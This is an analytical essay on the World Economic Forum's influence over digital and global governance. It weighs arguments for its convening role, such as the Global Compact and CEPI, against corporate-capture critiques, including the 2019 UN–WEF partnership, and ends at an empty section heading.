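# The World Economic Forum and Digital Policy: Technocracy, Elite Influence and the Evidence

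## What the World Economic Forum is, and what its critics mean by technocracy

The World Economic Forum (the Forum) is a not-for-profit foundation based near Geneva, Switzerland. It is best known for the meeting of business and political leaders it holds every January in the Alpine resort of Davos. Large companies pay for most of its work, which also includes regional meetings, reports, expert groups and policy centres. Much of this work concerns digital technology, including artificial intelligence, data, cybersecurity and digital money. Its supporters see it as a place where governments and companies can deal with problems that neither can handle alone. Its critics object that voters did not choose it, and many of them call its style of politics technocracy, a word with at least three meanings.

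Klaus Schwab, a professor of business policy at the University of Geneva, founded the organisation in 1971 as the European Management Forum. Garsten and Sörbom's *Discreet Power*, based on four years of fieldwork in and around the Forum's events, reports that the early meetings were mostly about how European firms could catch up with American management. The scope widened after 1973, when the fixed exchange rate system collapsed and war broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbours. The organisation first invited political leaders for January 1974. Two years later it began signing up what it called the world's thousand leading companies as members, and such companies still finance it. It took its present name in 1987, according to *A Partner in Shaping History*, the Forum's own chronicle of its first decades. By then Schwab wanted to reach leaders everywhere, not only those in Europe.

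Schwab had started from a theory of the firm, arguing in a 1971 book that managers should serve everyone with a stake in a company, including workers, customers and the surrounding community as well as shareholders. In 1973, participants at Davos turned the idea into a code of ethics, the Davos Manifesto, which added that a company needs enough profit to do any of this. The Forum later applied the same idea to world politics, arguing that a global problem, like a company, has many stakeholders, who should address it together.

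The World Economic Forum employs more than 1,000 people in six offices and runs 11 thematic centres, according to its *Our institutional framework*. The usual description of it as a body of about 1,000 companies still holds, since its chief executive, Alois Zwinggi, counted a record 973 partners in its *Annual Report 2025–2026* (2026). Christine Lagarde, the outgoing president of the European Central Bank, is due to become the Forum's chair in March, according to The Brussels Times' *Christine Lagarde elected president of World Economic Forum* (2026).

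Almost 3,000 people attended Davos in January 2026, including 64 heads of state and government and 830 chief executives, according to the same *Annual Report 2025–2026*. A summer meeting in Dalian, China, drew more than 1,800, and smaller gatherings focused on single countries such as Mexico and Türkiye. Between meetings the Forum runs 37 Global Future Councils, which are invitation-only expert groups. Business was the largest group when Garsten and Sörbom sampled participants in the Forum's meetings from 2011 to 2013, at 41 per cent. High-level public officials and representatives of non-governmental organisations each made up 16 per cent, and academics 13 per cent. The mix may have shifted since.

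The World Economic Forum's technology centres matter more for digital policy than its summit does. They form the 4IR Network, a set of national and regional centres that draft and pilot technology policy. The network is named after the Fourth Industrial Revolution, Schwab's term for a present transformation driven by digital, physical and biological technologies. The Forum's *The Fourth Industrial Revolution Network 2024–2025 Impact Report* lists 24 centres in 18 countries, with projects ranging from putting Serbian public services online to a national framework for quantum technology in Saudi Arabia. The Forum also has an alliance on the governance of artificial intelligence, with over 600 members from more than 460 organisations, according to Digital Watch's *World Economic Forum*, a reference-site profile in which the Forum refers to itself as "we". A newer platform brings regulators and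 companies together to discuss what the Forum calls agile approaches to new technology, meaning roughly that governments should make rules quickly, test them in pilots and revise them, with companies involved.

The Forum cannot pass a law, bind a state to a treaty or fine a company that ignores its advice. Fact-checkers pointed this out after a rumour spread that the Forum had banned the natural conception of babies. Full Fact's *The World Economic Forum is not banning natural conception* described the Forum as influential but without the authority to change laws, and Scott Moore of the University of Pennsylvania made the same point in Penn Today's *No, the World Economic Forum did not ban natural conception of babies*. Any effect it has on legislation must therefore come through others, such as a minister, a regulator or a parliament that takes up one of its ideas, which makes its influence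 harder to see and to prove.

### Why deciding what people discuss is a form of power

Agenda setting is influence over which problems and solutions decision-makers consider, as distinct from making the decision. In 2020, for example, the Forum published a toolkit for policy-makers on central bank digital currencies, which are digital forms of a country's official money. Digital Watch describes its purpose as providing a possible framework for weighing costs and benefits before a central bank goes ahead. The central bank still decides. But suppose such a toolkit had a long chapter on faster payments and nothing on whether people could still pay anonymously. This example is invented and does not describe the 2020 document. Busy staff who work through the toolkit may never raise the privacy question with their governor, who would then decide without considering it.

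Political scientists did not always count this as power. Robert Dahl, who studied New Haven, Connecticut, in the 1950s, looked at who got their way when officials made decisions. David Hubert's textbook chapter *The Nature of Political Power* gives Dahl's definition, which is that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. A study that follows Dahl looks at votes and orders, so the Forum, which casts no votes and gives no orders, would hardly appear in it.

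Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected in 1962 that a group can also win by keeping a conflict from reaching a vote. *Decisions and Nondecisions* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1963) called this "nondecision-making" and defined it as confining actual decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's values, myths, institutions and procedures. Steven Lukes argued in 1974 that both sides had looked only for cases where people already disagree, whereas the most effective use of power, as quoted in the essay *Lukes on power* (2010), "is to prevent such conflict from arising in the first place". People may come to want what suits the powerful. In the central bank's case, Dahl would ask who won the vote on the digital currency, Bachrach and Baratz would ask who kept privacy off the list, and Lukes would ask why nobody at the bank thought privacy mattered.

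Critics of the Forum rely heavily on these ideas, often without noticing how demanding the originals are. Bachrach and Baratz imagine a sentry who levels a gun at a man in uniform and orders him to halt, which he does. If the man is a trained soldier who believes in obeying sentries, and would have stopped for an unarmed one, the gun made no difference and the sentry exercised no power. A minister who returns from Davos and adopts a policy she already favoured is in much the same position. Lukes would presumably ask how the soldier or the minister came to hold the belief. That is a fair question, but critics who raise it bear a burden of proof, because Lukes himself held that claims about people's real interests must rest on hypotheses that evidence can refute. Otherwise, a critic could read every agreement with the Forum as a sign of its control.

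Counting successes can also mislead. Bachrach and Baratz give the example of a president who sends Congress only the bills it is likely to pass. All of them become law, but this does not measure his power over Congress. The Forum could likewise compile an impressive list of adopted recommendations by recommending what governments were about to do anyway. Judging its influence requires comparing what a government did with what it would have done had the Forum never raised the matter. That is difficult to establish, and few of the Forum's admirers or opponents try.

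The two authors also reserved the word "power" for cases where one party can threaten another with a loss, and used "influence" where no such threat exists. By that standard the Forum mostly has influence. The closest it comes to a sanction is withdrawing an invitation to Davos, as it did with North Korea in January 2016 after a nuclear test. Common usage is looser, and agenda setting can reasonably be called a form of power as long as the mechanism is clear. *Lukes on power* argues that Lukes's theory is weak on this mechanism, because it explains what we mean by power but does little to explain the institutions and resources through which some people come to have it. For the Forum, those would include invitations, draft policies, pilot projects and a say over the programme. The Forum openly tells prospective member companies that the more deeply they engage, the better they can shape its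 agenda.

### Three meanings of technocracy

The word "technocracy" first became famous in the United States in the winter of 1932–33, near the bottom of the Great Depression, when newspapers took up the ideas of Howard Scott and a circle of engineers. They believed that politicians and businessmen had proved unfit to run an industrial economy. They proposed that technical experts run it instead, across all of North America, and that certificates measured in units of energy replace money and prices. Public interest faded within months, although an organisation called Technocracy Incorporated carried on.

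Political scientists use "technocracy" more broadly, for government in which decisions are based on claims to expertise rather than on elections or political argument. The experts need not be engineers. An independent central bank that sets interest rates is technocratic in this sense, as was the Italian cabinet led by the economist Mario Monti from 2011 to 2013, whose ministers came from outside the parties. Technocracy is a matter of degree, however. Monti needed the votes of an elected parliament, and a legislature that hands a decision to experts can usually take it back.

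In popular speech, especially online, technocracy has come to mean control of people through technology. The fear is that digital identity schemes, programmable money and automated surveillance will together let somebody watch and steer everyone else. This concern is about how such systems affect citizens, whoever is in charge. It is distinct from a concern about rule by experts, since an elected parliament could build a surveillance state and a committee of economists could run a country without digital technology.

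A charge of technocracy against the Forum can be strong in one of these meanings and weak in another. The Forum is a poor match for the American movement. Both have held that trained people can manage problems on which politicians have failed, but Scott wanted to abolish the price system, while the Forum depends on corporate money and its 1973 manifesto treats profit as a necessity. The political-science meaning, government by experts, fits better, given the Forum's expert councils and policy toolkits. But the fit is weakened by the fact that businesspeople outnumber academics three to one at Davos, and some critics would say that commercial interests are only presenting themselves as expertise. The popular meaning requires different evidence, about what particular digital systems do and who ordered them. The Forum's publications on digital currency show that it is interested in the subject,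 but not that it controls anybody's money.

### States, stakeholders and secret plans

Much of the dispute is about who should take part in making international rules. In multilateral governance, states make the rules and are formally responsible for them. Governments negotiate and sign treaties and, in democracies, answer to voters for them. In multistakeholder governance, companies, governments, civil society groups and experts take part together. The standard example is the internet's system of names and addresses, which ICANN, a private non-profit corporation, coordinates with the involvement of all these groups. The Forum has promoted the multistakeholder approach for decades, partly because, according to Garsten and Sörbom, it regards the United Nations as too slow and too closed to anyone but states.

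The two models differ most over membership. There is broad agreement about which states exist, and each has a seat at the United Nations General Assembly. No comparable rule determines who is a stakeholder in artificial intelligence or who may speak for "civil society", so the convener tends to choose. People join the Forum's communities by nomination, under criteria the Forum sets. A defender can reply that many governments at the United Nations represent their populations badly, and that a cybersecurity treaty written without the companies that run the networks may not work. Both points are reasonable, but neither is a reason for the Forum in particular to choose the participants.

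Selection behind closed doors also invites suspicion, some of it in the form of conspiracy theories. A reasonable working definition of a conspiracy theory is an explanation of public events as the result of a secret and harmful plan by a small group. Such theories can be true, since conspiracies like the Watergate burglary do happen, but they need evidence of the plan itself, beyond the fact that powerful people met and later benefited. Many of the Forum's sessions follow the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. Critics can legitimately object to this lack of openness, but it is weak evidence of a plot.

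Some claims about the Forum describe events that never took place. One story claimed that Schwab had asked world leaders to give the Forum complete control over nations. Logically Facts' *WEF founder didn't ask for full governmental control over nations* found no credible report that he had said this, and connected the story to the Great Reset conspiracy theory, which claims that elites planned or used the pandemic to impose authoritarian world rule.

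### The positions and what divides them

That theory, which attributes the Forum's influence to a secret plan, is the most extreme of five positions on the Forum. The Forum itself argues that technology and its dangers cross borders, that companies hold much of the relevant knowledge, and that somebody has to bring companies and governments together. Critics of corporate capture respond that public bodies brought together with companies in this way end up serving the firms they should govern. Scholars who accuse the Forum of technocracy object to depoliticisation, the habit of presenting a choice between competing interests as a technical matter with one right answer. Sociologists, including Garsten and Sörbom, focus less on condemning the Forum than on explaining how a body without formal authority persuades anyone to follow it.

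Three questions divide these camps. The first is what separates criticism of the Forum from conspiracy theory, since a careful critic and a conspiracy theorist may quote the same speech by Schwab. The second is whether the Forum has changed what governments do about data, the internet and artificial intelligence, or has mostly given a platform to policies already under way. The third is whether its role is legitimate. Evidence of influence cannot settle that alone, because trade unions, churches and scientific academies also try to set agendas without standing for election, and few people would want to stop them from doing so.

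## The case for bringing governments and companies together at the Forum

Officials of the Forum usually defend it as a meeting place with no policies of its own to promote. Paul Smyke, then the head of its North American work, said before the January 2023 meeting that the Forum has no agenda and that the Davos programme only distils thousands of conversations with the people who attend (Washington Examiner, *Davos explains itself*, 2023). The World Economic Forum's *Making sense of Davos* (2012), written by an insider, argues that the world's biggest companies hardly need the Forum for lobbying, because they can see politicians in private whenever they like. It says they lack contact with people whose interests differ from theirs, and that they cannot properly understand their own interests without it. It also argues that a diverse funding base keeps the Forum from becoming beholden to any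 one interest. That answers the worry that a single company could dominate the Forum, but not worries about interests that large companies share.

The Forum's technology work goes beyond providing a meeting place. Companies that join its 4IR Network can "co-design" policy, according to the World Economic Forum's *We are closing the gap between technology and policy*. The Forum also takes a position on artificial intelligence by supporting guardrails and regulation, according to its *Our Impact 2024-2025* (2025). Smyke himself conceded that staff steer the discussions with an agenda. Defenders of the Forum therefore have to justify the drafting of policy as well as the hosting of meetings, and the drafting is harder to justify.

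Sympathetic scholars tend to accept that the Forum has power, and some argue that it has used that power well. Pigman's *The World Economic Forum* (2007) treats the Forum as a multi-stakeholder approach to global governance and includes a chapter on its dealings with its critics. According to the publisher's summary, the Forum began by promoting its members' agreed interests, and civil society then forced it to revise its remit and let more people take part.

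After protesters disrupted the World Trade Organization's 1999 meeting in Seattle, the Forum's leaders invited many of the campaign groups involved to Davos. In *The World Economic Forum and Transnational Networking*, Friesen (2020) found, somewhat to her surprise, that the Forum and the campaigners worked as allies for the cancellation of poor countries' debts, which led to a relief initiative by the G8 governments in 2005. She attributes the Forum's interest in such causes partly to its leaders' fear of a backlash against capitalism. The episode is good evidence that corporate funding does not keep every awkward subject off the programme, but it is a fairly mild test because the cost of the relief fell mostly on international lenders and the governments behind them, not on the Forum's member companies.

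### Four arguments

Defenders draw on four arguments, and often run them together.

According to the governance-gap argument, governments and companies need somewhere to act together. Markets, diseases and data cross borders, but a government's authority mostly stops at its own border, while large companies already operate in many countries. Garsten and Sörbom report that Schwab has blamed the world's troubles on "a lack of global governance". At Davos they met the president of an association of some 200 companies, who went further and told them that only business has the resources to deal with the serious problems.

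The argument from expertise is that regulators cannot write good rules for a technology they do not understand, and the companies that build it understand it best, or at least first. Regulators should therefore work with companies while drafting rules, especially if, as the Forum maintains, rules have failed to keep pace with innovation.

Another argument is that informal meetings can lead to cooperation sooner than formal ones. Formal negotiators have to defend the instructions they were given. In an informal meeting people can try out a compromise without committing themselves, and those who have met before are more likely to trust each other. Smyke gave the example of central bankers, who regularly see one another in Basel but less often meet finance ministers, let alone union leaders and chief executives. Rothkopf (2016), writing in the magazine *Foreign Policy*, also thought that visitors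 could learn a lot at Davos if they went there to listen.

The simplest argument is that governments are free to ignore the Forum. A body usurps authority only if it makes decisions that belong to somebody else, and the Forum cannot bind anyone. This is why Schwab could openly admit, in another remark that Garsten and Sörbom quote, that "we were not mandated by anybody".

### Kofi Annan's speech and the Global Compact

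The UN Global Compact is a voluntary scheme in which companies commit to principles on human rights, labour and the environment. It grew out of a speech that Kofi Annan, then the UN Secretary-General, gave at Davos on 31 January 1999. Annan argued that markets had spread faster than political systems could adjust, and that this imbalance could not last. He asked companies to uphold the principles in their own operations without waiting for every country to pass laws, according to the United Nations' *Secretary-General Proposes Global Compact on Human Rights, Labour, Environment* (1999). In return he offered help from UN agencies and political support for open markets. He also wanted to prevent campaigners from writing labour and environmental standards into trade agreements. He called their concerns legitimate but thought trade restrictions were the wrong tool.

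Much of the groundwork was done outside the Forum. Georg Kell, who worked in Annan's office and became the Compact's first head, recounts in *The Global Compact* (2005) that Annan had been courting business since his election in December 1996, and that the UN had issued a joint statement with the International Chamber of Commerce in 1998. In *Business Responsibility & Sustainability* (2025), he adds that the preparations took months and that the drafters tried the speech out on major stakeholders. The principles came from declarations that governments had already agreed, including the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Schwab had some part in the planning. According to the World Economic Forum's own chronicle, he and Annan discussed beforehand how to involve the participants.

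Davos provided an audience and much publicity. In his 2005 article, Kell wrote that nobody had planned or even imagined an initiative, but that the speech raised expectations that put the UN under enormous pressure to deliver one. The audience's reaction is less clear. Kell recalled in 2025 that one could feel every word sinking in, and that the speech made the front pages. A press report from the time, preserved by the Global Policy Forum, noted no immediate reaction from those attending. Both accounts may be right, in which case the press coverage mattered more than the audience's response.

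The follow-up happened away from Davos. In July 1999 Annan and the president of the International Chamber of Commerce agreed in a joint statement to continue the partnership (United Nations, 1999). A UN office of three people, short of money and expertise, then turned the idea into a working scheme. They launched it at UN headquarters on 26 July 2000 with nearly 50 companies, as well as trade unions and civil society groups. By 2015 it had over 12,000 participants.

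In its chronicle, the Forum calls the speech the genesis of the Compact, which seems fair, although it also credits Annan with a call for action on corruption that he did not make. The Compact's substance and authority came from the UN, but the venue probably did make a difference. Annan could have given the same speech to the International Chamber of Commerce, which was already working with him, but it might well have attracted less attention there, and attention turned the speech into an initiative.

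### The launch of CEPI

The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, or CEPI, funds vaccines against diseases that could cause epidemics. Companies have little commercial reason to develop these vaccines because the outbreaks may never come. The coalition launched at Davos on 18 January 2017 with an initial $460 million. According to CEPI (2017), Japan was to give $125 million over five years, Norway about $120 million, and Germany a first contribution of about $10.6 million, while the Gates Foundation and Wellcome, a British medical charity, promised $100 million each. More than half of the money came from governments. The Forum co-founded the coalition with India, Norway and the two charities, but was not among the funders.

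Most of the work of setting up the coalition was done before the ceremony. Four independent expert reports on the Ebola epidemic had called for a new system to stimulate vaccine development. The coalition already had an interim chief executive and a $1 billion budget target, and had chosen the MERS, Lassa and Nipah viruses as its first targets. Jeremy Farrar, Wellcome's director, called the event "only the formal launch" in BioEd Online's *Billion-dollar project aims to prep vaccines before epidemics hit*.

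If the Forum made a difference, it did so a year earlier. CEPI credits it with "a key convening role" at the 2016 Davos meeting and other events. The Forum helped to found CEPI, however, and the launch announcement gives no details of what anyone agreed in 2016. The claim is still plausible, because the project needed public money, charities, scientists and vaccine manufacturers, and none of them could have built it alone. Bringing them together may have saved months of separate negotiations, though how much time it saved is guesswork. I consider this better evidence for the Forum than the Compact, whose central idea the UN had worked out itself.

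### How far the arguments reach

The gap that defenders describe is real, as viruses show. Annan responded to it in 1999 by asking companies to change their own conduct, and also to press governments to give the UN the resources and authority it needed. Multilateral governance could fill much of the gap if states chose to pay for it. The argument shows that somebody should organise cooperation across borders, but not who should do it. A defender can answer that states have already tried, since the UN spent some 20 years discussing a code of conduct for transnational companies without reaching agreement. Critics of multistakeholder governance reply that the Forum has not been neutral. Policy Innovations' *Will Global Voluntarism Supersede Rule of Law?* (2013) describes it as an advocate of the shift from binding treaties to voluntary undertakings.

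Companies' expertise is a strong reason to consult them but a much weaker reason to share decisions with them. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Multistakeholderism* (2019) distinguishes "ancillary" from "executive" arrangements. In an ancillary arrangement, companies and other groups assist intergovernmental agencies, which still make the decisions, while an executive arrangement gives those decisions to the mixed group. The Global Compact falls in between, because it formally belongs to the UN but runs quite autonomously.

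Companies' technical knowledge is a reason to give them an ancillary role. Vaccine makers offered CEPI scientific advice and manufacturing capacity, and they could provide both without choosing which diseases came first. A regulator can likewise learn from companies through hearings, written submissions or a legal duty to disclose test results, and then decide without them. Regulators have some reason to keep companies out of the decision, because the company that knows most about a product also has the most to gain from shaping what regulators hear.

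Defending the executive kind requires a further premise, perhaps that companies will cooperate only if they share control. Companies do sometimes set terms. Business representatives made it plain to Kell and his colleagues that they would join the Compact only if it was voluntary. But this argument rests on companies' bargaining power, which is what worries the critics. Vaccines are also an easy case, because governments wanted something the manufacturers could supply. A rule on what online platforms may do with personal data, by contrast, would restrain the companies taking part in the discussions.

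Kell argues that the Compact was fast by comparing its 18 months from speech to launch with the two decades of failed talks on the code. The comparison is too favourable to the Compact, because the code's negotiators were trying to regulate companies, whereas the Compact asked them to endorse principles, learn from one another and, later, report on their progress, which was easier to agree on. Kell acknowledged in 2005 that nobody had systematically evaluated the Compact's net effect, and he relied on case studies and anecdotes. John Ruggie, who helped to run the Compact, is similarly measured about it in *global_governance.net* (Ruggie, 2021). He thinks that critics seriously underestimate its potential as a way for companies to learn, and that supporters may expect too much of it.

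A friendly setting does not guarantee trust. In January 2001, a day after Israeli and Palestinian negotiators finished talks at Taba in Egypt, Schwab chaired a session at Davos with Yasser Arafat and Shimon Peres. Both sides had agreed to be conciliatory. Peres kept to the agreement, but Arafat then denounced Israel in front of about 2,000 people and a live television audience. The Forum's chronicle describes the session as Schwab's biggest disappointment at any annual meeting. A televised session is a poor test of private diplomacy, so the episode is evidence only against the grander claims for the "Spirit of Davos".

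The argument that the Forum's frameworks are voluntary is correct about formal authority. A centre in the 4IR Network helped Rwanda's government develop a data law, for instance, but the Rwandan parliament passed it. However, a framework that starts out voluntary can become hard to refuse. Kell himself defended voluntary business schemes in 2025 partly on the grounds that they help prepare the way for regulation. Suppose a Forum working group writes a checklist for buying artificial intelligence safely, and a health ministry later makes it a condition of its contracts. A small software firm that had no part in the drafting must now comply or lose its biggest customer. The ministry made the decision, so the Forum has not strictly usurped its authority, but the firm still faces a requirement that outsiders wrote and that perhaps no parliament debated.

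How much this matters depends on where the content came from. The Compact's principles restated what governments had already accepted, and its organisers added one against corruption only after governments had adopted a global framework on it. A state that turned one of these principles into law would be enforcing an existing commitment. A technology framework that companies, officials and experts devise in a pilot project may have no such backing. Once it becomes a condition of doing business, its defenders can no longer justify it as voluntary, and need to show that somebody answerable to the public examined it first.

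## The charge that companies are displacing governments

Harris Gleckman, a sociologist who worked for the United Nations for 20 years, believes the Forum wants arrangements like these to take over much of what governments now do together. He worked at the UN Centre on Transnational Corporations, which dealt with the code of conduct that states never agreed on. His allies include the Transnational Institute, an Amsterdam-based network of activist scholars, and groups that campaign on food, health and digital rights. They call the trend "corporate capture". The Transnational Institute's *The corporate capture of global governance* also uses the phrase "privatized multilateralism".

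The critics claim that governments are losing decisions to groups that include companies, and that the decisions then favour companies. These claims need different evidence because either could be true without the other. A group that includes companies might take over a task from governments and do it in the public interest, while a trade ministry can serve an industry without any such group.

### The Global Redesign Initiative

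The critics rely most on the Global Redesign Initiative, a project the Forum convened in 2009, after the financial crisis. Gleckman (2016), in *Multi-stakeholder Governance*, reports that Schwab led it with two senior colleagues. Over 18 months, some 40 councils of executives, academics, officials and others wrote proposals on separate themes. The result was the World Economic Forum's *Everybody's Business* (2010), about 600 pages long.

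The report argued that the institutions built after 1945 no longer worked well. Inda and Russo summarise its reasons in *La diplomacia corporativa del Foro Económico Mundial* (2025). More states had influence, which made universal agreement harder, and economic power had spread, above all to Asia. The 2008 crisis had exposed failures of oversight, and talks on climate change and UN Security Council reform had stalled.

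The remedy started with a new definition of the international system, in which intergovernmental law and institutions would be "a core, but not the sole and sometimes not the most crucial, component". Where states could not all agree, "coalitions of the willing and able" would go ahead, often with companies and other groups as members. On the environment, the Forum favoured practical public-private schemes, even outside binding agreements. In fragile states, the government and outside funders would share responsibility for basic services through a "dual-oversight agency".

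Gleckman described the plans for the UN itself in the Carnegie Council's *WEF Proposes a Public-Private United "Nations"* (2013). The G20, a group of large economies, would become a permanent institution and brief the UN's Economic and Social Council every year. Companies and other non-state groups would hold sessions alongside the annual meetings of the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's food agency (FAO) and its education and culture agency (UNESCO). These sessions would help governments write policies that the corporate world was likely to take seriously.

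Gleckman calls the plan a "partial replacement" for government decision-making and points out that almost all of it could go ahead without a formal vote in any UN body. G20 members also sit in the UN, so they could keep a subject off its agenda and leave the other states with minor matters. That would be a nondecision in Bachrach and Baratz's sense. He also expects that if a company-led group is the first to define a problem, it will do so in a way that makes a market solution look best.

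The point about formal votes is important, because opponents can't vote down a change that needs no vote. "Partial replacement" is harsher than the original wording, which keeps intergovernmental institutions as a core and calls for broader mandates for them. Gleckman answers that the detailed chapters contain little of this. He found one new legal framework, a sort of Interpol for the oceans, and a larger mandate only for the International Monetary Fund. He is less convincing when he cites Schwab's 1971 stakeholder diagram, which puts the company in the centre and "government and society" in a single oval, because Schwab drew it to explain how to manage a company.

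The abstract for Lawrence (2010), in *Everybody's Business*, gives the initiative's purpose as stimulating "thinking and debate", so defenders can say that it was only a discussion. But its directors wanted more than discussion. They complained that public-private partnerships still had an "incremental, even experimental" role, and wrote that policy-making institutions would have to adapt before the role could become systematic.

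### How a mixed body forms, compared with a treaty

Governments usually start treaty negotiations, often through a vote in the UN General Assembly or an agency's governing body. A group of companies, a university institute, a senior UN official or the Forum can start a multistakeholder body by inviting others to join, and needs no public mandate to do so.

Any member state can normally send a delegation chosen by its government to UN treaty talks. In a multistakeholder body, the convener first decides which kinds of participant count, such as manufacturers, investors or patients, and then finds organisations and individuals to fill the places. Gleckman argues that people who would object, or whom the outcome would harm, tend to drop out at this stage. Those who remain rarely have a mandate even from their own organisation's board.

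Campaigners may still do better here than in treaty talks, where they can lobby and sometimes speak but only governments vote. Gleckman accepts that frustration with governments drove many groups to deal with companies directly. He also credits the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber, with transforming a significant part of the world market. But a seat gives campaigners less influence if the convener can give it to somebody more agreeable. Campaigners can also gain influence within an intergovernmental body. Flavio Valente, a food-rights campaigner, notes in a case study printed with Gleckman's essay that civil society won a strong role in the UN's Committee on World Food Security after the food crisis of 2007–08. In 2015 companies tried and failed to increase their seats in its advisory group from one to four.

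Once the participants are in place, they have to define the problem. Governments can spend a long time negotiating the wording of that definition, because it limits what they may later have to do. A mixed group can decide the scope among its own members and make it as narrow as the leading companies wish.

Agreement also means something different for states than for multistakeholder bodies. States adopt a treaty text under known rules of procedure, and in many countries parliament must approve it before it binds the state. A multistakeholder body writes its own rules, often keeps them confidential, and treats an agreement as reached when its members announce it. Governments may endorse the outcome afterwards, as the General Assembly did for the Kimberley Process, a certification scheme intended to keep diamonds from financing wars.

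The last difference is liability. A state that breaks a treaty is legally responsible to the other parties, even if no court can hear the case. A company that leaves a voluntary scheme is usually not liable to anyone, while any governments involved still have to answer to their citizens. Gleckman's example is COVAX, which supplied vaccines to poorer countries during the pandemic. Governments provided over three-quarters of its initial funding and the WHO helped to run it, but the WHO's director-general never put the arrangement to a vote of member states, according to Gleckman's 2023 paper for the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries. He says less about how states contributed to COVAX's troubles. Rich governments bought many of the early doses through their own contracts, so COVAX had to wait.

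Treaty-making often falls short of this description. States can refuse to ratify a treaty or withdraw from it, as the United States did from the Paris climate agreement. Gleckman concedes that after the Second World War the most powerful governments gave themselves special seats in the Security Council and extra votes in the financial institutions. Companies have also long taken part in treaty talks indirectly, by giving their views to a home government, which then presents them to the others. Some practitioners reject the contrast altogether. A paper by the Stanley Center, an American policy organisation, records their view that all governance is negotiated, so global governance is already multistakeholder. This describes fairly how influence works but overlooks responsibility. A treaty leaves a public text and a list of the governments that accepted it, so outsiders can at least tell who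 is responsible.

In 2016 Gleckman offered four remedies of varying severity. One was to ban multinationals from global policy-making, as the tobacco convention does for cigarette companies. Another, which many of the Forum's defenders could probably accept, was a new convention with rules under which multistakeholder groups could work as an adjunct to the UN.

### What developing countries could lose

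The South Centre paper argues that developing countries have the most to lose. They are the majority in the General Assembly, where each state has one vote, but their numbers do not help them in a body where all "stakeholders" are equal. There, an ambassador is one participant among many, next to executives who may have far more money and staff, and the founders choose which governments to invite. Gleckman calls this an erosion of sovereignty and lists it first among six harms.

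The second harm is the outsourcing of global governance to bodies without formal international authority. He argues that this causes the third, a decline in accountability and trust, because meetings are closed and members need not disclose conflicts of interest. The fourth is that rich countries, which have long had a target of giving 0.7 per cent of national income in aid, can point to corporate investment and claim that help is coming from elsewhere. Investors and lenders expect their money back, so these sums are not comparable to aid. The last two harms are a narrowing of policy to what yields a commercial return, and a diplomatic vocabulary in which the word "stakeholder" hides the difference between a government and a company.

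The point about votes is persuasive, but the evidence is uneven. Gleckman finds multistakeholder bodies working in the fields of ten of the 31 organisations on the UN system's board of chief executives, and says developing countries have few places in their leadership. One of his examples is the Financial Stability Board, where he counts seven developing countries among the 32 members of the steering committee. But that board consists mainly of finance ministries, central banks and regulators, so other governments, not companies, are responsible for any shortage of poorer countries there.

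His example of narrowed policy has a similar weakness. Governments adopted a goal of "affordable" energy for all in 2015, and he writes that Sustainable Energy for All, a partnership hosted by UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon, then dropped "affordable" from its terms of reference. But Ban had launched the partnership in 2011, so the omission cannot have been a retreat from the 2015 goal, though it may still reflect the partnership's priorities.

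Gleckman is particularly worried about new technology. He thinks leading firms in artificial intelligence, drones and gene editing are deciding how to govern their own sectors, with little or no involvement by states. A government would normally weigh the interests of a technology's owners against those of everyone else. He wants intergovernmental bodies to take on that role, both for individual technologies and for the digital world as a whole.

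Developing countries have sometimes pushed back successfully. In 2021 Ban's successor, António Guterres, called for a "high-level, multi-stakeholder" Summit of the Future in September 2023. Leaders of the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, told him that the General Assembly should lead the planning and that the date clashed with another summit. The UN moved the event to September 2024 and began to describe it as multilateral. Gleckman's account rests on an interview with one ambassador from the bloc, so it may overstate the group's role in the change. If it is accurate, states can regain control of a UN process when enough of them object.

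### The 2019 agreement between the UN and the Forum

On 13 June 2019 the two organisations signed a Strategic Partnership Framework at UN headquarters in New York. Amina Mohammed, the UN's deputy secretary-general, and Børge Brende, then the Forum's president, signed it while Guterres and Schwab looked on, according to IPS News. The framework was meant to speed up progress on the 2030 Agenda, which contains the 17 Sustainable Development Goals that governments adopted in 2015. The World Economic Forum (2019) listed six areas of work: finance, climate change, health, digital cooperation, gender equality, and education and skills.

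In the agreement's single sentence on digital cooperation, the UN and the Forum would seek to "advance global analysis, dialogue and standards for digital governance and digital inclusiveness" to "meet the needs of the Fourth Industrial Revolution". They would also promote public-private partnerships to retrain workers and prepare young people for new kinds of work. The UN agreement thus used Schwab's own slogan, the "Fourth Industrial Revolution". The reference to standards could matter most, because analysis and dialogue do not bind governments, whereas standards can be written into contracts and laws. The agreement does not specify who would write the standards or whose approval they would need.

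Most of the practical commitments concerned meetings and publicity. The Forum would invite the secretary-general to give a keynote speech at Davos, and his deputy and agency heads to other events. The UN would look into connecting its country coordinators with the Forum's network of young leaders, and the leaders of both organisations would review progress every year. The framework "is not intended to be legally binding" and gives companies no vote in any UN body.

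The UN's handling of the document helped the critics more than the document's contents did. Guterres's office never submitted it to the General Assembly for approval. In an article reposted by the Dhaka Courier, Gleckman complained that the text was on the Forum's website but not on the UN's, which showed only pictures of the ceremony and the pen. He adds in the South Centre paper that nobody could download the Forum's copy and that it disappeared within a week. He had transcribed the text and published it himself.

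In September 2019 more than 200 civil society groups called on Guterres in a letter to end the agreement, Common Dreams (2019) reported. More than 400 organisations eventually backed the letter, according to the Transnational Institute. They warned that the framework would give transnational companies "preferential and deferential access to the UN System". No clause grants such access. Still, yearly reviews and a standing invitation bring UN leaders into regular contact with an organisation that large companies fund, and lobbyists value such contact highly.

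On the day of the signing, the UN said that the memorandum outlined areas of cooperation to "deepen engagement" and speed up the 2030 Agenda (United Nations noon briefing). Neither Gleckman nor Inda and Russo report any direct answer to the protest letter. The UN came closest to a defence before the signing, at Davos in 2017, when Guterres said that it needed companies as partners to meet the development goals. That need does not explain why member states had no say in the memorandum's terms.

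In January 2020 the Forum signed a similar framework with the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, according to Modern Diplomacy's *World Economic Forum and OECD Sign Strategic Partnership Framework* (2020). Inda and Russo describe a later memorandum with the UN's climate convention and a joint effort with its environment programme, which helped companies align their positions before talks on a plastics treaty. This suggests that companies still thought the treaty worth influencing, which they would have had little reason to think if mixed bodies had already displaced governments. On digital policy, the Forum's corporate partners commented on a draft of the UN's Global Digital Compact and pressed for a formal role in governing data and artificial intelligence. Governments adopted the compact in September 2024.

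### Six strategies for getting close to the UN

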